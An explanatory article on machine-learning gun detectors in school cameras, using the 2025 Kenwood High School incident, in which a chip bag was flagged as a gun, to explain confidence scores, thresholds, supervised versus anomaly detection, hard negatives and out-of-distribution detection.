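# Why image classifiers flag ordinary objects as threats: learning a list of targets versus learning what is normal

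## How does a camera system decide that an object is a threat?

Automated threat detection software searches camera footage for dangerous objects, people or events. Schools, hospitals, factories and armies use it because no guard can watch hundreds of screens at once, and they often run it on cameras they already own. Engineers usually build this software with machine learning instead of writing rules for what a gun or an intruder looks like. They give a program many example images, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches the answers they want.

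An engineer can train a program on pictures of threats so that it finds more of them, or on footage of ordinary days so that it flags whatever does not fit. This choice largely determines which mistakes the system will make. In October 2025, a system that looks for guns raised an alert at a high school near Baltimore over a student with a bag of chips. The case is useful for learning the vocabulary because reporters, a state inspector and the students' lawyers have described nearly every step of it.

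### From a frame of video to an alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, and three football teammates were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Their coach had handed out Doritos after practice. A school security camera was filming them and sending its footage to Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert. Matthews (2026) describes it in the Newsweek explainer *What is Omnilalert?* as software that examines footage from existing cameras for objects resembling firearms. The county's school district adopted it in 2023 and was running it in all 165 schools by the spring of 2024, on more than 7,000 cameras by the district's count and 9,500 by the state inspector's.

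The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. It is therefore an object detector. An image classifier is simpler and returns one label for a whole picture, such as "gun" or "no gun". An object detector also returns a location. It proposes many rectangles in the frame, scores each one against each of its categories, discards those that overlap a better-scoring neighbour, and returns the rest. People often call both kinds of system classifiers, which is reasonable because a detector is more or less a classifier that runs on every rectangle.

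Both get their categories from training examples, which are images where a person has already marked the right answer. For a gun detector, that means many pictures in which someone has drawn a box round each firearm. The program scores a picture, then the training algorithm measures how far the scores are from the human marks and adjusts the program's numbers to shrink the gap. This is repeated for many pictures. Nobody tells the program that a gun has a trigger or can kill. It ends up with whatever mixture of shape, shade and surroundings best separated the marked boxes from everything else.

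The score itself usually comes out of a small formula at the end of the network. For each rectangle the network computes a raw number z, anything from strongly negative to strongly positive, and converts it into

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which always falls between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Engineers call s the confidence score. The operator picks a threshold, and the system raises an alert whenever the score is above it.

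Allen and his teammates sued in November 2026, alleging that Gun Detect scored the chip bag as a gun at 90 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a blog summary of the Guardian's report on the suit, calls this figure "confidence", while Matthews calls it the probability that a firearm was present. If it were a probability in the everyday sense, nine out of ten objects with that score would be guns, but nothing in the training ensures this. In the county's own record, fewer than one forwarded alert in a hundred required the police. It is safer to read the 90 per cent as a measure of resemblance, meaning that the rectangle lay well on the gun side of the boundary learned in training.

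If the allegation is right, the threshold that evening was also below 0.90. A threshold of 0.95 would have prevented the alert about the students, but it would also have prevented an alert for a real pistol that scored 0.92 because the light was poor or a sleeve covered the grip. An alert where there is no threat is a false alarm, and a threat that raises no alert is a miss. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, without making the detector itself any better or worse.

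Gun Detect's customers have also seen it miss guns. One school district tested the product on its own cameras in August 2022, and EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* records no detections from one parking-lot camera. An officer with a rifle was so far away that the camera captured only about 20 pixels per foot, and the tester found that failure understandable. But the system also missed a second officer, who drew his weapon and held it up well within the advertised range. The test is four years old, and the product may have improved since.

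A far more serious allegation concerns Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, in January 2025. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its system was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting began. The plaintiff has yet to prove this in court. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, a trade-press column on the case, highlights the claim that the company failed to warn customers how camera placement, lighting and distance limit the system. Under that claim, Omnilert could be liable even if its software worked as designed.

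### From the alert to armed police

When a score clears the threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image before it goes to the school. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told The Banner that the team verified the Kenwood image and sent it on because it "closely resembled a gun being held". The students' lawyers say the reviewers missed the error, in *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's campaign page for the suit.

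The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the county police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety should then look at the image and validate or cancel the alert. The department notifies the police if they validate it, and no one takes further action if they cancel it. Principals and other administrators receive the same notifications, but only to keep them informed.

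Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and the police department's Maryland Safe Schools facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it. A second text message announced the cancellation. If the matter had ended there, the Kenwood alert would have been one of thousands that the public has never heard of.

At 7:17 the school's principal, Catherine Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol car arrived at 7:23, seventeen minutes after the cancellation, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The system had produced only a score for a rectangle of pixels, which three people had looked at and dismissed, but the report included neither the score nor the dismissal.

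The reason Smith passed on a cancelled alert is partly in dispute. According to the students' complaint, as described in Bot Mutiny, Smith never acknowledged the cancellation, opened the alert more than ten minutes later, took a screenshot and sent it to the officer. The state's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated after complaints about the system, partly blamed the way the alert reached people's phones. The text message contained a link to the video, and investigators wrote that someone zooming in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation message. Smith told them of learning about the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds. A district spokesperson had also said, in a report carried by ABC 17 News, that the principal did not immediately realise the alert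 had been cancelled.

The account of what the officers did on arrival comes mostly from the complaint, as retold for an insurance trade journal in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). At least six cruisers pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns out. They ordered Allen and the other three to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and went through their backpacks. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

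### What set it off

The officers then looked at the alert image, and body-camera footage recorded their reaction. Several decided that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, the Baltimore television station WMAR reported. Allen thought so too when they showed it to him. Omnilert said that the lighting and other problems in the image had made the bag look like a gun.

The inspector general's office gave a different emphasis in its November 2025 report. According to The Banner, investigators wrote that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". It responded to the student's "hand movement, including its position and angle". Allen was holding an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near hip or pocket level. Matthews reports that the findings also cited the object's reflective properties.

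These accounts are more compatible than they first seem. An object detector scores a rectangle, and the rectangle at Kenwood held fingers, foil, glare and a hip. The district's assurance that "all alerts are based on objects, not individuals" fairly describes the categories the system reports, but the score can also depend on pixels outside the object. If the inspector general is right, the same bag lying flat on the bench probably would not have triggered an alert. "Movement" may also be a loose word here. If the software searches image frames, as the Banner describes, the hand's pose in a frame would matter more than its motion, though the coverage does not settle the point.

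Allen's family suspected a different cause. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, has said he believes the system picks out Black people. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports both his view and the inspector general's conclusion that there was no evidence of bias. According to The Banner, the office reasoned that the software ignores race and gender and responds only to a moving object. That doesn't rule out bias, because a detector with no category for race can still err more often on some people than on others, for instance if the cameras expose dark skin badly or the training images contained few dark hands. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would show whether this happens. Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the police had Allen and his friends been white, which can't be determined by auditing the software.

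### "Operated as designed"

Omnilert told CBS, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. The district's superintendent also said the program was supposed to send a signal so that humans could take a look. The district conceded that its staff had mishandled the cancellation, and it ordered retraining. Julian Jones, the county councilman who asked for a review of the technology, told The Banner that, in his experience as a fire chief, "you have multiple failure points" after something really bad happens.

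The students similarly divided the blame when they sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until there are proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. Omnilert has said it is reviewing the suit and is "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced". A county spokesperson declined to discuss pending litigation.

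The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events but disagree about whether an alert for a chip bag is a fault in the product. The complaint quotes Omnilert's marketing, which promises that Gun Detect can tell a firearm from harmless things like phones, tools and office supplies. By that standard, the Kenwood alert looks like a clear failure. The company says the software is meant to flag anything that closely resembles a gun, and that people then decide whether it is one. If so, the software "operated as designed," and the question is whether the design is adequate. The design also depends on reliable reviewers, and at Kenwood the company's reviewers and the district's reached opposite conclusions from the same alert within about two minutes.

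### Learning the targets and learning the normal

A supervised detector is trained on labelled examples of the categories it is meant to find. Gun Detect is one, according to every public description. The list of categories may contain only "firearm" or run to hundreds of entries, but it is fixed when training ends. A firearm detector has no category for a knife, a fire or a car on the pavement, so if one of these triggers an alert, the detector has mistaken it for a gun.

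The silence about unlisted things comes straight out of the arithmetic of training. Suppose that a rectangle carries the label y, which is 1 if a person marked a gun there and 0 if not. A standard penalty for the score s is

−[ y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s) ]

and the algorithm adjusts the network to make the total penalty small. With natural logarithms, a marked gun that scores 0.9 costs about 0.1, while a marked gun that scores 0.1 costs about 2.3. For an unmarked rectangle the costs swap over, so 0.9 is expensive and 0.1 is cheap. Every locker, tree, lunchbox and patch of sky in the training pictures is an unmarked rectangle. The algorithm pushes all of them towards zero, into one undivided heap that engineers call background. The trained detector therefore does not represent a lunchbox as a safe thing. It has only a boundary with guns on one side and everything else on the other.

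If an object never appeared in the training images, even unlabeled at the edge of one, the algorithm has not learned to raise or lower the score for that object. The score then depends on which side of the boundary between threats and background the object falls. Usually it falls on the background side, because most things look more like the rest of the world than like a pistol, but an object such as a crumpled foil bag in a half-closed hand can fall on the threat side.

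An anomaly detector is a system trained mainly on ordinary data, which flags what departs from it. Its engineers need no pictures of guns. They need footage of the place on days when nothing went wrong, and someone has to vouch that the footage really is ordinary, because a fight that breaks out by the bike racks every Friday will become part of the normal. From this the program builds a model of what the camera usually records. When a new observation x arrives, the model assigns it a probability p(x), and the system computes

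surprise = −log p(x)

which is small for things the model expected and large for things it did not. With logarithms to base 2, something the model expected half the time has a surprise of 1, and something it expected one time in a thousand has a surprise of about 10. Many video systems skip the probability and use a prediction error: the program predicts the next frame from the last few, and the surprise is the distance between the prediction and the frame that arrives. Either way the operator sets a threshold, as with a supervised detector, only now it applies to surprise, and the alert comes from unfamiliarity.

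How such a system would have responded at Kenwood depends on its training footage. If the engineers had trained it on evenings in the football season, four boys with snacks by the picnic tables would have been a very ordinary scene, and the glint of foil would have had to look very odd to trigger an alert. If they had trained it only on school hours, it might have flagged the boys simply for sitting outside after sunset, even without the chips.

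The alerts also give reviewers different information. A supervised detector draws a box around an object and names it, so the reviewer knows what to check for. An anomaly detector typically gives a region and a score, and the reviewer has to work out what is unusual there and whether it matters. In a school, the cause may well be a bench that someone has moved.

### Whitelists and blacklists

People sometimes call training on a chosen set of examples "whitelisting", because the engineer has listed what the program should recognise. In computer security, where the word comes from, it means nearly the opposite, since a whitelist names what to allow and everything else is blocked.

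A whitelist, now often called an allowlist, sets out what may pass. For example, a firewall with an allowlist accepts traffic only from the addresses on it. A blacklist, or denylist, sets out what to block, as when a mail filter stops known spammers and delivers the rest. A gun detector works as a denylist because it raises alerts only for the threats on its list. An anomaly detector's model of what is normal works as an allowlist, although no engineer writes out entries such as "students on benches, evening, October". The permitted set is the range of footage that is likely under the model.

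Training on positive examples produces a list of things that a program accepts as matches, and the operator decides what happens when it finds one. It is easy to mistake any program trained this way for an allowlist because it "accepts" the things on its list. A camera at a staff entrance, trained on labelled photographs of employees, opens the door only for them. The training method is the same as for a gun detector, which also scores images against a list of positive examples, but the door camera is an allowlist because its list holds the people who are permitted and everyone else is kept out. Whether a system is an allowlist therefore depends on what is on its list and what happens to everything else, not on how it was trained.

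How a system treats unlisted objects also determines how an intruder can evade it. An intruder can get past a denylist by not looking like anything on it, and past an allowlist by looking ordinary. A camera of either design will miss a handgun at the bottom of a school bag, because the bag looks ordinary and resembles nothing on the denylist.

### Four cases

The table sorts cases by whether the object matches the list of threats and whether it is dangerous. For each combination, it gives an example and shows what each design would typically do.

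| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the list of threats** | A visible gun. Supervised detector: alert. Anomaly detector: alert, provided that guns were absent from its ordinary footage. | A chip bag that resembles a gun. Supervised detector: false alarm. Anomaly detector: probably no alert, where people often eat snacks. |
| **Does not match the list** | A person creeping along under a cardboard box. Supervised detector: miss. Anomaly detector: alert, provided that boxes do not normally move there. | An unfamiliar harmless object, such as a sousaphone on its way to band practice. Supervised detector: no alert. Anomaly detector: false alarm. |

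The chip bag is in the top row because the rows record what the detector matched, and it matched the bag to "gun", although nobody had put chip bags on a list of threats. Sorted by what it really was, the bag would be at the bottom right beside the sousaphone, where a supervised detector should raise no alert. The person under the box, a trick US Marines have used to get past a detector trained on people, belongs in the top row but ends up in the bottom one because the box hides a listed target. In both errors, the supervised detector puts an object in the wrong row because of how it looks.

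The anomaly detector correctly identifies the sousaphone as unfamiliar, but the alert wrongly treats unfamiliar as dangerous. The system would also miss any danger that the camera records every day, because it would treat familiar as safe.

Neither a supervised detector nor an anomaly detector measures threat directly, whether the object is a chip bag or a gun. Matthews notes that some of the county's alerts involved replica weapons, where the software correctly matched the shape of a gun but the object was not a firearm. A supervised detector that flags a school resource officer's holstered pistol has recognised a real gun but raised a false alarm, because the officer is allowed to carry it. An anomaly detector trained on that school's corridors would treat the holstered pistol as normal, and might also give a low anomaly score to a similar pistol on someone else's belt.

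## Why can a bag of chips score as a gun?

A supervised detector learns only to separate the marked boxes from everything else, so any feature that helps it do so can raise the score, including one that nobody would use to describe a gun. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. It may label an airplane a cat or a dog with high confidence because the airplane happens to share some feature that separated cats from dogs in the training pictures.

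Pistol detectors seem often to have relied on the hand. A group at the University of Granada trained an early pistol detector for video on internet pictures sorted into two categories, pistol and background. It generally worked well, but it also flagged phones, banknotes, purses and cards. *Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning* (Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the model treated the way people hold a pistol as a key feature of pistols. This fits the Maryland inspector general's finding that the Kenwood system responded to the position and angle of Taki Allen's hand. Someone holding a snack by the hip curls their fingers around it much as they would around a pistol.

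### What the score compares

The confidence score is also relative. A network with K categories produces K raw numbers for each rectangle, z₁ to z_K, and the usual way to turn them into scores is a formula called the softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The softmax scores always add up to 1. With only two categories, gun and background, the scores depend only on the difference between the two raw numbers. The softmax then reduces to the sigmoid, the formula for s in the previous section, where z is the raw number for gun minus the raw number for background.

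Suppose gun leads by 2.2. Since e^2.2 is about 9.0, its share is 9.0 / (9.0 + 1), or 0.90, which is the figure in the Kenwood complaint. The raw numbers are invented because the vendors' models are not public. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) criticize most commercial surveillance products as black boxes that users can neither inspect nor tune. The arithmetic still holds for any network that ends in a softmax. Two changes to the example show what the 0.90 leaves out.

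| Raw number for gun | Raw number for background | Raw number for snack packet | Score for gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | not on the list | 0.90 |
| −7.8 | −10 | not on the list | 0.90 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.14 |

The softmax uses only the lead, so it ignores the fact that both raw numbers in the middle row are very low, which might be a sign that neither category fits. Looking at the raw numbers directly would not necessarily help, because the training penalty also depends only on the leads and so never fixes what a "low" raw number means. In the bottom row the rectangle resembles a gun as much as it did in the top row, but the list now includes something it resembles more.

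Many detectors score each category with its own sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Such a detector can give every category a low score for a region of the image and report nothing there. But it still compares each category with whatever counterexamples the training images contained.

The list affects real detectors too. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that look for whatever categories the operator types in, using forest scenes where a search team might look for a missing person. When the operator typed only "person", three of the detectors often mistook belongings for people, and 63 to 79 per cent of their false detections of a person overlapped the kind of object a hiker might leave behind. Adding the belongings to the list removed many of these errors for several of the detectors.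 It would have done little for another model, GLIP, which detected about 21 people per image in scenes that contained none, at a threshold of 0.25. Only about 6 per cent of GLIP's false detections of a person overlapped any belongings.

### Everything else in the world

A gun detector cannot list every harmless object, so it relies on a background category. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) describe detection, in any design, as two decisions. The detector first decides whether a rectangle holds an object of interest or background, which gives an "objectness" score, and then decides which category the object belongs to. Training determines the first decision only for things similar to the training examples, so it matters which harmless objects appear in the training pictures.

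Some datasets for weapon detection include ordinary objects only by chance. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) uses 15,251 images: 5,080 of guns, 5,101 of heavy weapons and 5,070 of knives. None belongs to a weapon-free class. Ordinary objects appear only if they happened to be near a weapon when someone took the photograph, so a hand holding a chip bag would probably be at the edge of the picture, if it appeared at all.

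The obvious remedy is to add pictures of harmless objects that resemble the target. The penalty formula in the previous section shows why these are much more useful than random pictures. If a rectangle has the label y and the score s, the slope of the penalty with respect to the raw number z is s − y. The slope is 0.001 for an unmarked patch of sky that scores 0.001, and 0.90 for an unmarked chip bag that scores 0.90. One such bag, which engineers call a hard negative, therefore pushes the network about as hard as 900 patches of sky.

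In July 2026, Dumitru and Spînu trained a weapon detector on pictures of harmless objects as well as weapons. They merged two public collections into 14,336 images and relabelled every firearm, blade and blunt weapon as a single category, "weapon". One collection also contained 2,071 phones, banknotes, wallets and cards. They deleted the labels of these objects but kept the pictures, so that the training algorithm would penalise any weapon detected there. On 2,191 test images, 94.3 per cent of the detector's weapon boxes were right (its precision) and it found 90.2 per cent of the weapons (its recall). They credit the harmless pictures for the high precision, but they give no result for the same detector trained without them. About four-fifths of the test images contained a weapon, whereas weapons are rare in a school corridor. The next section covers how this difference affects precision.

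Wu and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison with road scenes instead of weapons. A detector already trained on driving footage made 701 false detections on 1,000 test pictures of objects that resembled its categories but did not belong to them. They then trained it for another 20 rounds on its original data plus about 2,000 pictures of look-alikes from a different collection, treating everything in the new pictures as background. False detections on the 1,000 test pictures fell to 133, while accuracy on the original categories dropped by about one percentage point. False detections also fell from 666 to 85 on pictures of quite different objects, so the benefit was not limited to look-alikes.

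The loss of a percentage point is an average over all the objects in the test, so it can hide larger losses on some of them. Training on look-alikes lowers the scores of anything on the same side of the boundary, which may include a real pistol half hidden in a hand. In the driving experiment, accuracy on small and partly hidden objects stayed about the same. Wu and colleagues think this was probably because the detector was already poor at them, so the result is not reassuring for finding guns in footage from a distant camera.

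### Pistols, phones and purses

The Granada group collected photographs of six things that people hold in similar ways: pistols, knives, phones, banknotes, purses and cards. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues then trained classifiers on cropped pictures and tested them on 1,170 new crops. Their best version combined fifteen small classifiers, each trained to separate one pair of categories. It recognised 289 of the 294 pistols. Of the 406 harmless objects, it misclassified eight as pistols and six as knives.

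Most of the improvement came from the pictures rather than the arrangement of classifiers. An ordinary six-way classifier trained mainly on internet pictures had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 80 per cent. It reached 91 per cent after the researchers added their own photographs, including some from surveillance cameras, and removed the blurred ones. Splitting the problem into pairs added about two more points.

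This test was easier than a real corridor in one respect, because every crop showed one of the six listed objects. A chip bag would have had to be classified as one of them. The group also ran a full system on four staged surveillance videos, in which a detector proposed rectangles and the pairwise classifiers checked them. When the detector passed on everything that scored above 10 per cent, the check removed up to 56.5 per cent of the false detections over all six categories. When it passed on only rectangles above 90 per cent, the effect ranged from a 34 per cent reduction in false detections to a 17 per cent increase. Second classifiers seem to be good at removing low-confidence errors but much less reliable on high-confidence ones like the one at Kenwood, which allegedly scored 90 per cent.

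False-alarm rates for weapon detectors vary widely with the harmless pictures in the test. *Real-time Weapon Detection in Videos* reports a false positive rate of 0.07 per cent on 33,000 images without weapons, or about 23 images. The Granada classifier mistook 14 of 406 hand-held objects for weapons, which is 3.4 per cent, or roughly fifty times the rate. These are different models doing somewhat different tasks, so the ratio means little in itself. But a buyer who sees only the smaller kind of figure would need to know how many of the harmless pictures showed something in a hand. The 0.07 per cent rate also involved a trade-off, because that detector found 94 per cent of the rifles but only 74 per cent of the handguns.

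Das, Amini and Wu (2025) report the same difficulties in *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*. They tried several models designed to recognise actions in video, and none detected guns well. They blame the tiny size of a gun in the frame, poor video quality, similar objects held at unusual angles and a shortage of labelled gun footage. They propose training a network on still pictures of guns first, then applying it to video.

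Most gun detectors are general models adjusted on a small specialised set of images, and this approach has a known weakness. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) found that every adjustment method it tested lost accuracy when pictures containing no target were added to the test, because the detectors were too confident on those pictures.

*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) instead proposes giving the detector the person's pose as well as the object's appearance. This should help with a gun-shaped bracket on a wall, since nobody is holding it. But it might make an alert like the one at Kenwood more likely, because the pose there was apparently part of the problem.

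Waiting for more frames also helps. Dumitru and Spînu accept a weapon only if it scores above 0.7 and persists over several frames. They measured the benefit of waiting on their fire and smoke detector, where false alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1. Waiting removes brief errors, such as a reflection that looks like flame for an instant, but not errors that the detector repeats in every frame. Their licence-plate reader, which takes a vote over many frames, still failed on plates that it misread nearly every time. A weapon detector may well repeat its error in the same way when a boy stands still with a bag in his hand.

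### Confidence far from the training data

The harmless objects discussed so far resembled the targets, but neural networks can also give high scores to inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The argument has four steps.

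1. As long as no unit switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the whole network is linear. Each raw number is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.
2. The switches divide the space of possible inputs into regions, with a different linear formula in each. A network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many regions.
3. Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a factor α. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it later. Because there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves, and this region extends to infinity.
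4. Inside that last region, the lead of one category over another has the form aα + b. Unless two categories have exactly the same weights there, for almost every starting image one category has a lead over all the others that grows without limit. Its softmax score then approaches 1.

For instance, suppose the lead of gun over background is 0.2α − 1. At α = 16 the lead is 2.2 and the score is 0.90. The score rises to 0.993 at α = 30 and 0.9999 at α = 50. The network becomes more confident as the input becomes less like anything in the training data.

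Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixels have a maximum brightness. To test how much of the effect survives, they scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28, depending on the training dataset. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid brightness range, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

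A network can also give high scores to ordinary pictures unlike those it was trained on. One trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles, had an average top score of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kind. Its average was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.74 on photographs of classrooms. An even split across the ten categories would give 0.10.

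Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training and penalised the network for being confident about them. This lowered the average score on noise to 0.10 without making the network worse at its original task. The stronger version of the method also lowered the score on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. But the score stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs that resemble the training images but show other categories.

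The Kenwood chip bag appeared in an ordinary frame from a school camera, held by a teenager at a distance and in light that a gun detector should be able to handle. The alert looks more like the result of a slightly misplaced boundary between guns and other objects, in a region with many training examples, than of extrapolation to images unlike the training data. Extrapolation probably explains some other strange alerts.

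### Letting the system abstain

Engineers have tried to repair both problems by letting a system decline to answer. Open-set recognition sorts inputs into known categories and rejects any that fit none of them. Out-of-distribution detection decides whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two as branches of one effort to detect when inputs have changed from those seen in training. Both typically compute a score for unfamiliarity and abstain when it is too high. Most of these methods differ from an anomaly detector because they take the score from inside a supervised network, which learned only to separate its own categories.

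Wu and colleagues set out a simple method for object detectors. The engineer runs the finished detector over a calibration set of pictures containing only known objects. For each rectangle that the detector reports, she records its feature vector f, the list of numbers in a late layer from which the network computes its scores. The average of all these vectors is the centre c. The unfamiliarity of any new rectangle is its distance from that centre:

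g = ‖f − c‖

She then sorts the calibration distances and sets a cut-off τ so that 95 per cent of them fall below it. With 1,000 calibration rectangles, τ lies just above the 950th smallest distance. When the system is running, a rectangle with g below τ keeps its label and can raise an alert. Any other rectangle becomes "unknown" and cannot raise an alert. This cut-off rejects one in twenty correct detections, which in a gun detector are real guns.

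A popular refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, uses a separate centre μ_c for each category and measures

d = min over c of (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

where Σ describes how much the features vary within categories. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training examples hardly vary. Another family of methods ignores distance and abstains when the highest softmax score is low. That would not have stopped an alert that scored 0.90.

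The idea works very well for faces. Dumitru and Spînu enrolled 96 people and accepted a face as known only if it was close enough to one of theirs. The system identified the enrolled people 97 per cent of the time and rejected all 4,069 strangers. Face networks learn from huge collections to place different people far apart, even people who were not in the training data, so distance can help tell a stranger from the enrolled people.

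Distances inside a network trained on only a few kinds of object are much less informative. Wu and colleagues compared seven unfamiliarity scores on the false detections that remained after their look-alike training. With the cut-off set to keep 95 per cent of the known objects, the best score in each test still accepted between 49 and 70 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Part of the reason was a handful of genuine but unusual examples. Some birds, for instance, had rare shapes or colours and lay so far out that the cut-off had to move outwards to include them, which let in more unfamiliar objects. A gun detector's calibration set would presumably contain unusual examples too, such as a pistol photographed end-on.

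In the same experiments, better training removed more false detections on the driving footage than abstaining did. The best filter alone reduced them from 701 to 363, look-alike training alone reduced them to 133, and the two together reduced them to 80.

A filter of this kind also cannot raise an alert for a threat that the detector missed; it can only cancel false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) points out that such a filter can score only the rectangles that the detector proposes, and that detectors learn in training not to propose unlabelled kinds of object.

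### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to measure?

A chip bag held like a pistol may not look unfamiliar. The filter measures distance using the same features the detector uses to compute its score, so a bag that scores 0.90 as a gun may well lie among the real guns. The filter would then not flag the bag as unusual, which is correct by its own measure.

Li and colleagues generalize this objection. A distance method measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a method based on softmax scores measures how unsure the network is about which label to assign. Neither measures whether the input belongs to one of the known categories. They argue that no adjustment of the formulas can fix this, because training only on the known categories does not require a network to learn what separates them from everything else.

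Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is pure guessing. Using the Mahalanobis distance as the score gave an AUROC of 0.537. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and it had not learned the features to do so.

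A known tendency in training makes this worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that, in deep classifiers, the differences between examples of the same category shrink towards zero, and finds a particularly severe loss of detail in networks trained on a single kind of image. A detector with one category, "gun", trained on one kind of camera footage seems at risk of the same loss.

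Li and colleagues also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Other useful information was present but hard to find. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten percentage points on average, but those directions differed for each unfamiliar set, so they cannot be chosen without knowing what will turn up. Across 14 models, the methods based on softmax scores and their relatives accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average when set, as is usual, to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones.

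One reply to the objection is that some of these failures come from flaws in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark in which one of the supposedly unfamiliar categories had been part of the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911. Wu and colleagues had found a similar flaw in a benchmark for object detectors, where about 13 per cent of the detected objects in the "unfamiliar" pictures belonged to known categories, which inflated error rates by 6 to 10 percentage points. However, *Decodable but Not Detectable* presents its result as complementary to the objection, because Li and colleagues worked with clean benchmarks.

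Newer tests mostly support the pessimistic view. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tried 21 scoring methods on supervised networks, and at the 95 per cent setting every combination of method and network accepted most of the unfamiliar images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes the apparent gains from combining several scores largely to tuning the methods on the same unfamiliar dataset used to test them. Such tuning doesn't help with an object that nobody anticipated.

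Li and colleagues consider the most natural repair to be an extra category for "anything else", trained on examples. They tested this on a small scale by training a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra category, since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. So the extra category protects against things like those in its examples, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply the right ones for an open-ended setting such as a public road. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that methods with labelled unfamiliar examples tend to do better, provided that the examples are accurate and cover the range of unfamiliar things well.

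A school is an easier setting than a road. Students carry many things, but not an endless variety, and each alert that a reviewer cancels provides a labelled picture of a look-alike from the same camera that will film the next one. If a vendor added the Kenwood frame and others like it to the training set, the score of a foil bag in a half-closed hand would probably fall. The porcupine experiment suggests that a harmonica or a folded umbrella might still score as high as before. The vendor would also have to check that the added pictures had not lowered the scores of small pistols in half-closed hands.

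## Why are most alarms false even when the detector is accurate?

Even if a vendor retrained its gun detector so that it hardly ever mistook a snack for a gun, most of its alerts would probably still be false, because almost everything a school camera films is harmless. Over millions of harmless views, even a tiny error rate produces more alerts than the few views that contain a gun.

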